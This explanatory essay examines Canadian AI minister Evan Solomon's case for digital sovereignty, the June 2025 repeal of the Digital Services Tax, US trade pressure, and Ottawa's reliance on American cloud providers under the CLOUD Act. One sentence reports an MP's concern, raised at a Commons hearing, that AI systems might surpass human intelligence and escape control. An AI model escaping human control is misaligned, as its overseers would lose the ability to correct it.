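# Evan Solomon on digital sovereignty and Canada's technology relations with the United States

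## Solomon's argument for digital sovereignty and the trade dispute behind it

Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on 13 May 2025, about three months into a trade war with the United States. Since then Solomon has argued for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide how to govern and use the data and computer systems it depends on, without coercion by another state. He wants Canada to keep its most sensitive data under its own law and to own part of the infrastructure behind artificial intelligence (AI), while Canadians continue to use American technology. Disputes about his position concern a tax on technology companies that Canada cancelled in June 2025, its reliance on American cloud companies and AI models, and public money for Canadian data centres and firms.

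Solomon, a former journalist, won the riding of Toronto Centre in the election of 28 April 2025 and entered cabinet two weeks later, as paNOW's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025) reported. Until then, AI had fallen largely under the industry minister. Solomon's remit is narrower than his title suggests. His ministry is part of the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. He leads on the national AI strategy and on privacy law for businesses, but other ministers handle government purchasing and online harms. In 2025 François-Philippe Champagne was finance minister and Dominic LeBlanc was responsible for trade with the United States, so Solomon has mostly defended tax and tariff decisions that fall outside his portfolio. There is no public list of what Carney expects of him. In the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence*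 (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 14 April 2026, Senator Denise Batters complained that he had received only the general mandate letter sent to the whole cabinet.

### The trade war

In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed broad tariffs on Canadian goods, citing border security. He later narrowed them to goods that fall outside the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA). Over the following months he added separate duties on steel and aluminium, copper, and autos.

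Canada answered with counter-tariffs, then withdrew most of them. In August 2025 Carney exempted American goods covered by CUSMA and said that this matched the American exemption. But CP24, a Toronto news channel, pointed out that the United States was charging 50% on steel and aluminium while Canada charged 25%. Ottawa had also cancelled the technology tax, introduced a $1.3 billion border plan, named a "fentanyl czar" and brought forward the date for meeting its NATO spending commitments. In early September a television interviewer asked Solomon whether there was a point at which Canada would stop conceding and walk away. He replied that there had been "no capitulation", that most goods still crossed the border freely, and that matched tariffs would keep the negotiations on track.

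These duties were on goods and affected data and computing only indirectly, but they showed Canadians that their closest ally would put pressure on them where they depended on it. John Ruffolo, a Toronto technology investor, told a conference in October 2025 that he had been losing hope that Canada would ever act on digital sovereignty. He believed the trade war had woken the country up, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tech leader John Ruffolo hopeful Canada will take digital sovereignty seriously* (2025). Solomon draws the same connection when he speaks of a geopolitical realignment coming with a technological one.

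However, a government's willingness to tax imports does not show that it would switch off a neighbour's computers. Closer evidence came only in June 2026, when the US government told the American AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most powerful models, an order it later relaxed.

### What Canada could own or rent

A cloud provider rents out computing and data storage over the internet. The largest are the American firms Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers. A hospital that uses one keeps its records and runs its software on the provider's servers, in buildings called data centres, instead of buying its own servers.

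Compute, which Solomon likens to fuel, is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time.

Solomon distinguishes digital sovereignty from data residency, which is the storage of data inside a country's borders. He told the Senate that a data centre on Canadian soil is not enough because data in an American company's cloud could still be subject to the CLOUD Act. This 2018 US law allows American authorities to compel providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it is stored. So when he talks about control, he means control by law and ownership as well as by location.

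### Build or rent

Solomon has made his case piecemeal, in speeches, interviews and hearings. Assembled in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and firms and public services across the whole economy will come to depend on it.
2. Whoever owns the infrastructure sets the prices and the rules.
3. A foreign owner, or the state with power over that owner, can cut off the service.
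4. A country that builds none of this infrastructure has to rent all of it, on those terms. Canada should therefore build some.

Solomon discusses the first step most fully in BetaKit's *Q&A*, an interview that the Canadian technology news site published in July 2026. He compares AI to rural broadband, the national broadcaster and pencils in schools, all of which governments helped spread because everybody needed them. He lists manufacturing, farming and health care as sectors already using it. But the claim that everybody needs AI is still largely a forecast. In the year to mid-2025, only about 12% of Canadian businesses said they used AI in producing what they sell, according to a figure from the government's strategy cited in Toronto Life's *Minister of AI Evan Solomon says Canada can’t let Silicon Valley decide*. The government's target is 60% by 2034, so Ottawa is encouraging the dependence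 it wants to insure against. This is consistent if adoption is coming anyway, since it then makes sense to own something before it arrives, but the urgency of the argument depends on the government's own adoption target.

On the second step, Solomon says little directly about prices, only implying the point with the word "rent". He says much more about rules. At the event that Toronto Life covered, the moderator asked whether he trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to shape Canada's future. Solomon answered that what mattered was whether he wanted them making Canada's rules, not whether he trusted them, and that he did not want this because nobody had elected them.

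Solomon has a concrete case to support his argument. After the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, objected that the company's own safety protocol had it reporting to the FBI, and demanded a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The episode supports his argument by illustrating how a foreign company's procedures can follow the institutions of its home country, but it also shows a government making demands of a company whose servers it doesn't own. Solomon's privacy bill would likewise regulate companies by what they do with Canadians' information. Canada can write such rules without owning the servers, although ownership may make them easier to enforce.

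The third step is the most important. In September 2025 Solomon said that Canada needed a "digital economy that someone else can't decide to turn off". A customer whose cloud provider charges too much can switch to another, but switching to a company in the same country gives no protection if that country's government can cut off service. That is the best reason for treating compute differently from other imports, and Solomon told BetaKit that for some people the restriction on Anthropic's models had been a moment of clarification. However, different assets guard against different kinds of cut-off. A Canadian-owned data centre keeps Canadian software running if an American cloud company withdraws, but it doesn't restore access to an American model that the US government has withheld. For that, Canada needs a usable model from somewhere else.

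Solomon's actual policy is looser than the fourth step of his argument, which usually sounds like a strict choice between building infrastructure in Canada and renting it elsewhere, or between making the rules and following someone else's. He told senators that Canada would invest where it had a competitive advantage, partner where it needed to, and buy where it lacked parts of "the entire stack", the layers of technology that an AI service needs. His argument therefore supports building some of the stack in Canada, but leaves open how much. It works best as a case for insurance against losing American suppliers. A domestic supplier would not have to match them at everything, but it would have to be good enough to keep hospitals and government departments running, with some disruption, if Canada lost access to them. In the meantime, having a domestic alternative would give Canadian buyers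 some bargaining power.

### Not solitude, but choice and safety

Solomon uses the phrase "Sovereignty is not solitude" to head off the charge that he wants to isolate Canada. At the 2026 Web Summit technology conference in Vancouver, he followed it with "We are going to do business with the United States" and added that the Americans were Canada's biggest customer. Koetsier reports in *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’* that at the same event Solomon presented Canada's technology alliance with Germany as an alternative to "the hyperscalers or the hegemons", meaning the giant cloud companies and the great powers.

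Solomon presented digital sovereignty partly as a matter of choice. He told BetaKit that Canadians wanted the best tools in the world, including American ones, and that he was not trying to cut anyone off from them. For him, sovereignty meant that the country's most important data should not depend on others or be open to their coercion. When the interviewer mentioned that Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models, defines sovereignty by access and agency, Solomon agreed and put choice first.

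This definition is modest and defensible. A department could use an American model every day and still count as sovereign, provided it could switch to another when necessary. But it is also easy to claim to meet this standard. Moving years of records and software to another supplier takes money and time, and an alternative that can't be adopted quickly is of little use in a crisis. Judging whether Canada has the choice Solomon describes would require knowing how quickly its important systems could switch and what they would lose.

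Solomon made his claim about safety on 5 February 2026, in testimony recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). He was describing the three pillars of his coming strategy, which were build, empower and protect. He put data centres under "build" and also under "protect", "because we believe sovereignty is a form of safety". He seems to have meant safety from other people's power over Canadian data. When asked later in the hearing how the government could ease worries about sovereignty while negotiating with an increasingly hostile neighbour, he began with the privacy of Canadians and their children.

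That is true of only some dangers. Canadian ownership can reduce the risk that a foreign court or government obtains a patient's file, but it does not make a chatbot less likely to harm a teenager. It also has little to do with the danger Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, raised at the same hearing, that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and escape control. Solomon responded to Thériault with a separate measure, a $50 million investment in Canada's AI safety institute. The slogan fits the risk of foreign access to data well, but when used loosely it makes spending on data centres seem as urgent as preventing the other harms.

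### From June 2025 to December 2026

Solomon's commitments changed less over these eighteen months than his reasons for them. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, sovereignty was one of four priorities, alongside a larger AI industry, wider adoption and public trust. He promised to use government "to champion our champions", and gave Cohere as the example. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) highlighted his wish to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

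By September, Solomon was making his case much more forcefully. At ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, he called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time" and compared digital infrastructure to the national railway. Much of his argument was still economic. Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025) reports that he did not want Canada to be a "farm team" that raised companies for foreigners to buy and move. He also told reporters that keeping sensitive data subject to Canadian law was a core principle, a position he has held since.

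Six weeks later he sounded less single-minded. *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says* (Reevely, 2025) gives the two aims equal weight in its headline, but the article reports him saying that getting Canadians to use AI tools was more important than avoiding farm-team status. These aims can conflict in the short run, since for many small businesses the quickest way to adopt AI is to subscribe to an American product. Solomon's talk of choice, which became prominent in 2026, is partly a way of accommodating that conflict.

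Solomon's speeches in early 2026 tied sovereignty to security and world politics. In Calgary in March, he said that the political and technological realignment "poses real challenges to our sovereignty" but also offers opportunities, according to Global News' *Federal government looking to support Canada’s AI industry* (2026). In April he told the Senate that Canada had to move "from reliance to resilience". When the national strategy, AI for All, appeared on 4 June with billions for data centres and compute, he summed it up as trust, opportunity and sovereign control. Sovereignty had gone from one of four priorities to one of three themes, so its formal standing had barely risen, but the government now used it to justify far more of its work, from electricity supply to critical minerals.

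He returned to ALL IN in September 2026 and centred his speech on the build-or-rent argument. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026 : Ottawa veut bâtir l’IA au Canada*, quotes him defining sovereignty as partnership with those who share Canada's values. This test differs from choice and is harder to apply to the United States, which had figured as a customer in Vancouver. In Berlin on 3 November he met German, French, Dutch and Swiss counterparts. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the shared approach as "sovereignty through partnership" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). Relying on Germany is still relying on a foreign state. The argument for doing so is that several suppliers are safer than one, and that Berlin is less likely than Washington to exploit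 Canada's dependence. The trade war has made the second point more persuasive, but it is still a judgement.

Solomon's most recent statements put safety first. In November 2026 he called the safety of Canadians, their privacy and their data the "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). On 3 December he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the world needed a global AI safety board very soon, an idea he and Carney have both been promoting, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. This is a change from June 2025, when he said that international constraints on AI had not worked and that the United States and China had no desire to accept any.

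## The cancelled Digital Services Tax and the charge of yielding to Washington

Less than seven weeks after Solomon joined the cabinet, the government dropped a tax on large technology companies because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Carney and Champagne made the decision, not Solomon. But it was an early test of whether the new government could resist coercion over its digital laws, and the government backed down over a weekend.

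### How the tax worked

The Digital Services Tax (DST) was a 3% tax on revenue rather than profit. A multinational can book its profits in a low-tax country, but it can't easily move its users. The tax applied to companies with at least €750 million (about C$1.1 billion) in worldwide revenue and at least C$20 million in Canadian digital revenue, according to *Ignoring the Warning Signs*, a June 2025 post by Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. It covered revenue from online advertising, social media, the sale of user data, and online marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber.

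A company owed nothing on the first C$20 million of such revenue each year. A firm with C$1 billion would therefore pay 3% of C$980 million, or C$29.4 million, even if it lost money. The tax would take about 29% of the firm's profit if it kept 10% of that revenue as profit, and about 7% if it kept 40%.

The tax also applied to revenue earned since 1 January 2022 (PwC, *Canada intends to rescind its Digital Services Tax Act*, 2025). The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, therefore covered three years, and the firm in the example would have owed C$88.2 million at once if its revenue had been steady. Gillies (*U.S. trade talks resume after Canada rescinds tech tax*, 2025) put the total bill for American companies at US$2 billion. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

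The tax formally treated Canadian and foreign companies alike, but most of the firms big enough to pay it were American, including Amazon, Google and Meta. Ottawa said it would have preferred an international agreement and that the tax was a stopgap until one was reached. Other governments had agreed to hold off on new digital services taxes while they negotiated at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Geist writes that Canada was the only country to introduce one despite that moratorium. The Biden administration had also objected to the tax and begun a formal trade dispute.

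### A weekend in June

Earlier in June 2025, Champagne had told reporters that the tax was "in force and it's going to be applied", CTV News reported. On Friday 27 June, Trump called it "a direct and blatant attack on our country" and ended the trade talks. He and Carney spoke by phone on Sunday, and that night Canada announced that it would rescind the tax and halt the next day's collection. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) said that Canada was acting "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement", and that the talks would resume with the aim of reaching a deal by 21 July.

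That date came from the 30-day deadline Carney and Trump had set at the G7 summit in Alberta earlier in the month. Canada had given up the tax to regain the talks and timetable it already had before Friday.

The deadline then passed without a deal, and there was still none in late November 2026. Repealing the tax in law took nine months. The government put the repeal into its budget bill in November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) backdates the repeal to 20 June 2024, as if the tax had never existed. Some companies had paid early, and the bill provided for refunds with interest, as Digital Policy Alert's *Budget Implementation Act including provisions repealing Digital Services Tax Act* records.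 The tax was still on the books during those nine months, but it would have given Ottawa little leverage because the government had publicly promised to repeal it.

### Solomon's "no capitulation"

Solomon was talking about the counter-tariffs that Carney had just dropped when he said "no capitulation" on CTV on 2 September 2025, adding "zero, never, never". The interviewer, Vassy Kapelos, pressed him on whether Canadians might see the move as "elbows down", a play on the Liberals' combative campaign slogan. He said he didn't want to simplify a complicated negotiation in that way. CP24's article on the interview lists the cancelled tax among Canada's other concessions, but none of the remarks it quotes from Solomon mention the tax.

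His matching argument doesn't apply to the Digital Services Tax, even if it holds for tariffs. A government imposes a counter-tariff in response to a tariff, so it can withdraw the counter-tariff and say that the two sides are level. The tax came before the trade war, and the United States gave up nothing comparable when Canada dropped it.

Solomon does not appear to have commented publicly on the cancellation itself. His closest remark came six days earlier, in a discussion of how AI companies might compensate artists for using their work. *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he called setting the level of payment "pretty tricky" and cited Ottawa's trouble with the DST and the Online News Act, a law meant to make platforms pay news publishers. This suggests that he saw how hard it was to make American technology companies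 pay, but not whether he wanted to keep the tax.

LeBlanc defended the decision before the Commons trade committee, saying that it was not a giveaway and was "part of a conversation" with the Americans, Western Standard reported. The Conservative MP Adam Chambers asked him to name one concession that Canada had received. LeBlanc replied that it was part of an active negotiation, but did not name one.

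### What Canada got for it

The government's case is that the tax was small compared with the trade at stake. It would have brought in roughly C$1.4 billion a year, while Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and was facing steep American tariffs on metals and autos. Even modest relief for those industries could be worth more than the tax. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said afterwards that the tax would have been a "deal breaker", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Commerce Secretary thanks Canada for dropping tax*. If he meant it, Canada could not have reached a deal without dropping the tax.

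Canadians would also have paid part of the tax. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce called the cancellation "savvy" because it expected the cost to fall on Canadian consumers, businesses and investors. Google had already started adding a 2.5% fee to Canadian advertisers' bills in 2024. The tax was 3%, so Canadian businesses were covering most of it, at least for advertising on Google.

Critics disagree about what was wrong with the retreat. Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University, conceded that Canada might have had to drop the tax eventually. But according to Gillies, he objected that Carney had dropped it merely to get Trump back to the table. Béland called this "a clear victory for both the White House and big tech" and said it made Carney look vulnerable to the president's outbursts.

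Geist disliked the tax and thought the government had brought the trouble on itself. In another post, *Canadian Government Caves on Digital Services Tax*, he argues that Ottawa ignored years of warnings, hardened the opposition by making the tax retroactive, and then used its bargaining chip too early. It could have postponed the first payment and traded away some or all of the tax in a wider agreement. Britain did something similar, keeping a 2% tax within a broader deal with Washington and promising to negotiate on digital trade.

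The British comparison is weaker than it looked in 2025. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax and singled out European countries, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty on countries that impose tax* (2026). On its face, the threat would cover Britain. A smaller Canadian tax might have survived the summer of 2025 and then caused the same dispute a year later.

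Geist's point about timing is harder to answer. Postponing the tax by a month, before Trump ended the talks, would have done Ottawa very little harm and left it with something to trade. Nobody can know what Canada could have got for the tax, but it gave it up in exchange for a meeting. The government's bet on a wider deal may have been reasonable at the time, but it has not produced one so far.

Carney has since changed his explanation. On 21 September 2026, after the talks had collapsed again, the Bloc Québécois leader, Yves-François Blanchet, asked him in the Commons whether he would reconsider. "No," Carney replied, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won’t backtrack on digital services tax* (2026). Legree's *Carney shuts down idea of reviving digital services tax* (2026) quotes his reason, that Canada did not need "specific taxes that impact affordability for Canadians".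 That is a respectable argument, and the Chamber of Commerce had made much the same one in 2025. But when the finance department announced the cancellation, it gave the anticipated trade deal as the reason, and affordability would have been an equally good reason never to impose the tax.

### The American demands that followed

Dropping the tax did not end American complaints about Canada's digital laws. Canada's broadcasting regulator had said it would require large streaming services such as Netflix to put 15% of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content. In June 2026 the government said it would eliminate that requirement too.

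By mid-August the two countries had the outline of a deal on metals, autos and lumber. Trump paused planned 50% tariffs on billions of dollars' worth of Canadian goods for three days while officials finished the documents. On 18 August Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, posted that the deal would include "digital trade alignment", but he did not define the phrase. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that argues for Canadian economic sovereignty, voiced alarm about it, The Logic reported. The Wire Report's *‘Complete capitulation’* (2026) surveyed experts' guesses, and its headline is close to the phrase Solomon had rejected a year earlier.

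Geist's guess in *Culture Off the Table* (2026) was more mundane and perhaps more plausible. He thought Washington wanted formal commitments on the DST and the streaming payments, since Canada had already conceded on both. On this reading, the United States was still bargaining over a tax Canada had already repealed, to stop it from coming back.

The talks failed late on 21 August. The trade lawyer Barry Appleton writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026) that the Americans spent the last hour on Canada's "discoverability" rules, which are not yet in place and would make streaming services promote Canadian and French-language work. Carney refused, also citing late demands on autos and sovereignty, and the tariffs took effect the next morning. AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026) reported that he promised to match them "dollar for dollar". A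 few days later, Greer played down the cultural side, telling the CBC that the Americans were focused on "the tax element" and understood why Canada would want to promote francophone material.

So the government did eventually reject a digital demand, even though the immediate consequences were much more severe than those Trump had attached to the tax. Geist sees a pattern in which the government was willing to cut the payments that foreign companies make for Canadian culture and news, but not to give up its power to regulate how they distribute and promote culture.

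Canada's former chief trade negotiator, Steve Verheul, said in October that Washington would not simply drop its complaints about the Online News Act and digital sovereignty. He thought Canada could gain strength by working with allies that have similar interests, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (2026). Later that month, Canada and the European Union finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, Canada's first standalone treaty of this kind. Officials had not released the text, but Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expected it to follow the EU's earlier agreements.

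The talks with Washington had also resumed. *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that on 19 November Canada's negotiators argued behind closed doors for a deal soon instead of waiting out Trump's last two years. Three days later, Greer said the two sides were close. By 25 November he was describing them as stuck on steel, aluminium, autos, "et cetera", according to *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative* (Caruso-Moro, 2026). It is unclear whether the "et cetera" includes digital laws.

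### Does the lost tax weaken a policy of building?

Cancelling the Digital Services Tax did not set back Canada's digital sovereignty by much in budget terms. The tax was expected to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, a substantial sum that Ottawa could have spent on data centres or Canadian AI companies. But Ottawa had not reserved the revenue for them, and it has since promised billions for computing without it.

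The tax would have done little for Canadian competitors either. The four kinds of revenue it covered did not include server rental or AI model sales, so it would not have made Amazon's cloud more expensive relative to a Canadian one. It also would not have brought any hospital records under Canadian control. Someone can consistently accept Solomon's case for owning infrastructure and think the tax was a bad idea.

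The Canadian Shield Institute's *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026) argues that whenever digital policy comes up in the talks, Canada seems to concede something to save car manufacturing or dairy. American negotiators had seen Canada drop a tax within a weekend of a threat, so they had good reason to try again. But it is difficult to show that the retreat caused the later demands, since Washington had also complained about Canadian digital policy under Biden.

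It is clearer that Washington treats taxing foreign firms and building domestic ones as connected. Its annual report on trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, covered two things that Solomon's plans depend on. It objected to the federal policy of buying Canadian, according to Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026), and for the first time it listed Canada among countries seeking greater control over their own data, as Geist (2026) noted in April.

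If Geist is right that Ottawa gives up payments and defends its power to regulate, rules about who can access sensitive data should be fairly safe. Government contracts are more exposed, because when a department chooses a Canadian supplier over Amazon or Microsoft, the American company loses revenue, and Greer says his side cares about money.

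## Reliance on American cloud companies and AI models

The federal government spent almost C$1.3 billion on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google between 2021 and September 2025, and more than C$1 billion of that went to Microsoft. The total covers the entire government, though some accounts attribute it all to National Defence, since Conservative MP Todd Doherty had asked about spending by all "government departments or agencies", according to his question on openparliament.ca (2025). The amounts for National Defence in rdnewsNOW's *National Defence using U.S. cloud services for ‘mission critical’ applications* (2025) add up to about C$13.4 million, or 1% of the total.

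Spending is a poor measure of dependence, though. That 1% pays for Amazon to host systems that the air force uses to coordinate and maintain its aircraft, and for the Microsoft cloud that supports the military pay system.

American firms own nearly a third of Canada's 283 data centres, according to BetaKit's *AI minister won’t rule out American involvement in Canada’s “sovereign” cloud*. That share is a poor measure of reliance because it gives small and enormous sites the same weight. Appleton (2026), in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, cites a federal estimate that over 80% of Canadian cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure. Federal departments choose cloud providers from a list of eight approved companies. Osborne (2025), in *What Does a 'Sovereign Cloud' Really Mean?*, notes that seven of them are American; the other is ThinkOn, a Canadian firm.

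After Amazon closed its Quebec warehouses in early 2025, the federal industry department, which houses Solomon's ministry, reviewed its dealings with the company. Osman (2025) reports in *Documents reveal why Ottawa can’t stop using Amazon Web Services* that officials found the government "very reliant" on Amazon's cloud. They estimated that moving the department's own services, which include systems for the patent office and the Competition Bureau, would take two or three years, and that the replacement would "almost certainly" be another hyperscaler. In the months after the closures, Ottawa gave Amazon's cloud arm more than C$9.7 million in new contracts.

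Canadian organisations also rely on American companies for much of the software that runs on these servers. In Policy Options (2026), Joshua van Es, who works in corporate law and founded a data-sovereignty research platform, traced the owners of more than 750 online software products used by Canadian organisations. He found that companies subject to the CLOUD Act run two-thirds of them and that Canadians own 17%. Even among the 201 products that offer storage in Canada, one in three has an American parent company.

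### How the CLOUD Act works

Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators' access to data depends on who controls it. Suppose they want the contents of an account that a Canadian hospital keeps with Microsoft in Toronto. They must first persuade a US judge that there is probable cause to believe someone committed a crime within US jurisdiction, and the warrant must specify the types of data they want. Once served with the warrant, Microsoft must hand over the data if it is in the company's "possession, custody, or control". Microsoft can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant on the ground that complying would break Canadian law. But no Canadian judge reviews the request, and Appleton writes that nobody has to notify the Canadians affected.

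The law still applies to data stored in Canada, because Microsoft can retrieve a file in Toronto from its offices in the United States. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would pass French government data to American authorities only with French approval.

Canadian-owned providers may also be subject to the Act, which covers any provider under the jurisdiction of US courts. A foreign company can come under that jurisdiction by doing enough business in the United States. Appleton thinks the Act almost certainly covers BCE, the parent of Bell Canada, because it bought an American internet company in August 2025. Telus, another big Canadian telecom company, has more than 1,600 employees in the United States.

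Canada uses the same kind of power. According to Geist's *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police demanded data held by OVHcloud, a French provider, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company had a presence in Canada. So the CLOUD Act is less exceptional than Canadian debate often suggests, but Canadians have more reason to worry about it because American companies hold so much of their data.

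The Treasury Board, which sets the rules for how federal departments run their systems, accepted most of this in a white paper released on 31 October 2025. According to the summary of the paper in CFJC Today's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025), Ottawa can keep full legal control of its data only if it runs a service itself or uses providers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction. But the paper did not call for a break with American suppliers. *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty* (Osman, 2025) describes the paper's subject as managing "interdependences" on foreign technology.

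### What Solomon has said about American providers

In late October 2025, Solomon told reporters that there was "a lot of hype" around the CLOUD Act, though "for real reasons". He said American authorities could not "just come in and grab your data" because they needed warrants. Asked whether American companies could take part in Canada's planned sovereign cloud, a service meant to stay under one country's law and control, he said there might be "room for multiple players" and that the government was still working out what sovereignty meant. In a CBC interview around the same time, he said a warrant covered "a very specific kind of data, one time".

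Solomon struck a different tone on 14 April 2026, when Senator Katherine Hay asked him what would protect Canadian data from foreign reach. According to the Senate of Canada transcript, he called local storage "not enough" and promised that sensitive government data would be under Canadian law in Canadian data centres, "full stop". He said very sensitive data would need "a fully Canadian sovereign cloud", but there might be "different models" for other data, which leaves room for American firms.

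These statements are compatible, because a law can be narrow and still be foreign. In October Solomon was mostly talking about how often the Americans might use the CLOUD Act. In April he repeated that the act requires warrants, but he was mostly talking about whose law should apply at all. The April standard is much stricter, because no safeguards in a US court would satisfy it.

The effect of the April promise depends on what counts as very sensitive. Osborne, a researcher at the Canadian Shield Institute, notes that Ottawa already bars commercial clouds from holding anything above "Protected B", the level for information that could cause serious injury if it leaked. Solomon didn't tell senators whether he meant only material above that level, which would make the promise close to existing practice, or Protected B as well. Including Protected B would require departments to move work they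 now run on American clouds, which the industry department's estimate suggests would take years.

The government has started buying a sovereign cloud. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* from February 2026 describes a procurement that gives priority to providers that Canadians own and control. This test is stricter than the one in the general Buy Canadian policy, under which, van Es writes, a foreign-owned software company can qualify as Canadian by having a single office in the country. He wants bidders to disclose their parent companies and the foreign laws that apply to them, which would be an inexpensive fix.

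On 15 June 2026, the Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder asked Solomon at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology how his new privacy bill would work if Canada had no sovereign cloud and the data fell under the CLOUD Act. Solomon described the privacy assessments that companies would have to complete and a regulator with power to enforce the rules. These measures may well improve how companies handle data, but they would not stop an American court from issuing a warrant for it.

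### Two-key security and a patient's file

The main "different model" that Solomon described to senators was what he called "two-key security". The customer encrypts its data so that nobody can read it without a digital key, and keeps a key that the cloud provider doesn't have. An American court can still order the provider to hand over the file, but the provider can produce only encrypted data. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to decrypt data or stop them from offering customer-held keys, according to *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (2025), a briefing from Osler, a large Canadian law firm. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) likewise states that a government can't compel a provider to turn over data that the provider has no technical means of reading.

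Solomon said the data would stay secret but acknowledged that "you might lose access to the tools to use that data".

Encrypting stored files is routine, but software usually has to decrypt a record to search it or display it to a doctor. If this happens on the provider's machines, the provider may then be able to see the record. Osler mentions a partial solution called confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the data during processing so that the provider can't see it.

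In each example below, a Canadian hospital stores a patient's record with an outside company on a server in Canada. The outcome depends on which company it uses and who holds the encryption keys. In the two Canadian examples, the company holds them.

| Who holds the record | Could a US order reach it? | Could the US cut off service? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) US provider that holds the keys | Yes, in readable form | Yes |
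| (b) US provider, with keys held only by the hospital | It could reach the file, but not in readable form if the encryption holds | Yes |
| (c) Canadian firm with US operations | Possibly, if a US court finds that it has jurisdiction and that the firm controls the data | Less easily, though the firm may depend on US software or chips |
| (d) Canadian firm with no US presence | Not directly; US investigators would have to ask Canadian authorities | Only through the firm's own suppliers |

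A file can be more private on an American cloud where the customer holds the encryption keys than with a Canadian company that has American offices and holds the keys itself. The Canadian company offers better protection against a shutdown. A hospital that wants both kinds of protection could hold its own keys and either use a Canadian host or stay with an American one and keep an up-to-date copy elsewhere, along with software that can open it. The copy costs money, and it may not work if the hospital never practises switching to it.

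Even a Canadian firm with no American ties offers less protection than the table suggests. Van Es describes a hospital that uses separate foreign-owned products for staff scheduling, patient intake, records and messaging. If an American company owns the records software and can log in to it, American authorities could use a warrant to get a patient's file from that company, even though the host is Canadian. Appleton adds that internet traffic between two Canadian addresses often passes through the United States.

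Solomon's promise to senators was about government data. Hospitals mostly answer to the provinces, so patient records could stay on an American cloud even if Ottawa kept his promise in full.

### How much to restrict American providers

Osler argued in October 2025 that all this effort targets an unobserved danger, since there were "no documented cases" of a foreign government or police force obtaining Canadian businesses' data from a cloud service. The big providers' published figures show that they very rarely disclose business customers' content stored outside the United States. In 2021, British Columbia loosened its strict rules about keeping public-sector data in Canada so that public bodies could use modern tools. Osler would keep the strictest safeguards for uses such as national security and match the rest to the actual risk.

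This is good evidence that such access is rare, at least for businesses. It is weaker evidence that access never happens, since the providers' reports usually don't separate out data stored in Canada and the people affected may never find out. It also describes a period in which American authorities mostly followed their own procedures. Osborne doubts that this will last, given President Trump's record of disregarding legal norms, and regards American-run clouds as incompatible with sovereignty however the companies market them. Refusing to take the risk is reasonable for military systems but very expensive for routine uses such as booking meeting rooms.

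Appleton's proposals are more specific. He would move the military's Microsoft-based collaboration system to infrastructure outside US jurisdiction, require customer-held encryption keys for sensitive government data, and set stricter purchasing rules for more sensitive data. He would also suspend the talks, under way since 2022, on an agreement that would let American police send requests directly to Canadian providers. He objects only to suppliers that a foreign state can compel to disclose Canadian data, not to all foreign suppliers.

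Geist doubts that the right suppliers exist. A small Canadian firm may be able to avoid American jurisdiction, but it lacks the money to build a robust alternative to Amazon. A big telecom company has the money, but its American business ties expose it to US court orders. He calls this Canada's digital sovereignty catch-22. For the patient's file, the host safest from US court orders is also the least likely to be able to serve a whole hospital system.

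That objection is strong against treating Canadian data centres as protection from the CLOUD Act, but weaker against building them as insurance against a shutdown, when a Canadian company with an office in Seattle would still be useful. It also assumes the provider can read the data, so customers holding their own encryption keys would ease the problem for a big telecom company much as it does for Microsoft.

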